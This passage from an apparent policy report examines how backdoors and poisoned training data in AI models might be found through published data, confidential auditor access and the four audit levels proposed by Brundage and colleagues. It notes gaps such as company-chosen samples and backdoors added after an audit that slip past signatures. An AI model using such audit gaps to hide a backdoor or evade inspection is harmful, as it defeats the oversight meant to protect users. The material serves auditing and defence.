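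The disagreement about deterrence is harder to settle. Zingg and colleagues doubt that a small risk of exposure will deter a dishonest developer, and they worry that openness gives users a false sense of security. Yet their own comparison shows that a closed developer with a backdoor must avoid suspicious outputs and pass any required tests, while an open developer must also conceal the backdoor from everyone who examines the data, code and weights. Exposure would seriously harm an established company, although the company could blame an outside poisoner. It would matter much less to someone who released a single model under a false name.

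On balance, publishing training data makes it easier to investigate a suspected backdoor and somewhat riskier to plant one. It does not assure ordinary users that a model has no backdoor.

### Confidential access for auditors

A developer could avoid many of the drawbacks of publication by showing the material only to selected inspectors. Zingg and colleagues suggest that a government or an outside auditor could examine a closed model's weights, data and pipeline under a confidentiality agreement and make unannounced checks on the version the company serves. The public would then have to trust the inspector and, unless the inspector could link the training data to the weights, trust that the developer had shown the real data. Zingg and colleagues warn that government approval tends to inspire trust even when the inspection could not establish that the data were real.

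Stephen Casper and colleagues had already argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They say auditors need white-box access to study a model's internal activity, search more efficiently for inputs that make it fail, and fine-tune it to expose hidden behavior. They also ask for "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. Auditors could work through restricted interfaces or on secure premises to protect trade secrets. The trials with planted secrets support part of this argument, since white-box access helped most when investigators also had an earlier version of the model.

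*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) turns these ideas into a detailed proposal. Miles Brundage leads the work at AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent audits of AI companies, and Casper is a co-author. The table shows what the auditor would receive at each of the proposal's four levels of assurance and what the public would still have to take on trust.

| Level | Weights | Other versions of the model | Training data | Training logs | What the public must trust |
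|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | No, only an API that also gives token probabilities | Through the API | No, only the company's statements about training | No | The company's statements |
| 2, moderate | Partial view of internal activity | Partial view | Subsets | Samples | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3, high | Yes | Yes | Yes | Detailed, with cryptographic records | That monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
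| 4, very high | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tamper-evident, with checks of the hardware | The cryptography, the hardware checks and several independent audit teams |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they described level 3 as very difficult at best and level 4 as infeasible. They thought that with enough investment, level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year.

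At level 1, an auditor would be unlikely to find a backdoor with an unusual trigger. The auditor would have a better chance with control over the raw text that enters the model, because the most successful tools in AuditBench relied on it. The company could give the auditor this control without revealing the weights.

Level 2 would give the auditor some data to search. A random 1 per cent of a corpus with 250 poisoned documents would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one. But if the corpus had 15 billion documents, the sample would contain 150 million, so the auditor would probably need a suspected trigger to find any poisoned ones. If the company chose the sample, it could leave out anything incriminating. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits at the first two levels are unlikely to expose deliberate deception.

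A search service might be more useful than a sample. The company would keep its full corpus on its own computers and let the auditor search it for phrases, such as "seven copper lanterns", and read the matching passages. The auditor could then search the whole corpus while seeing far less of it than if the company handed over millions of documents. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that software could analyse or summarise very sensitive material for the auditor. The auditor would have to confirm that the service covered the data the company used in training, perhaps by checking it against a hash published beforehand.

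At level 3 the auditor would have the weights, the training data and a cryptographic record linking them. That would be enough to run all the detectors, trace suspicious outputs and check for undeclared training. But nobody has yet produced a practical record of this kind for a model as large as the leading ones. Even with the record, an auditor without a lead would still have to search billions of training documents.

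An audit can also examine the wrong model. A company may have many versions at once, including some adapted for a particular customer or government. At level 2, auditors would use statistical signatures to check that the model they tested is the one customers receive. The signatures might miss a backdoor added after the audit, because the altered model behaves normally on nearly all inputs. For open-weight models, comparing hashes of the tested and released weights shows whether they are identical.

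Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditors have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and they mention Enron and Wirecard. They want AI auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit, and a separate body would read the full reports and could inspect the audits themselves. These rules would make it harder for a company to influence its auditor, but they would not make poisoned documents easier to find.

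### What developers have granted

As of January 2026, companies had given outside testers much less than these proposals call for. Brundage and colleagues report that testers rarely, if ever, received training data, access to a model's internals, or even basic documents about its training. Most used a public API or had early access to a model before its release, seldom for more than a few weeks and sometimes for only days.

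A few arrangements went deeper. OpenAI and Anthropic let the US and UK government institutes test models before release, and ran pilot projects with the non-profit groups METR and Apollo Research. To the knowledge of Brundage and colleagues, the most these testers had received was:

- access through an API, including to versions with fewer safety restrictions
- the model's written reasoning
- a limited number of internal documents
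- one staff interview
- private assurances from the company about specific claims

None of this would let a tester search for poisoned documents or run a detector that needs the weights.

METR also read an unredacted version of one of Anthropic's safety documents so that it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. This shows that an outsider can vouch for secret material without revealing it, and a company could let an auditor do the same for its training data. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested secure hardware that would protect the company's model and the tester's questions, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

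Developers' participation in outside testing is also uneven. Google DeepMind says it uses outside testers but usually does not name them. Meta, Mistral and xAI have worked with them less consistently. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. Many of those models have open weights, so anyone with enough computing power can examine them after release, but the training data usually remain secret.
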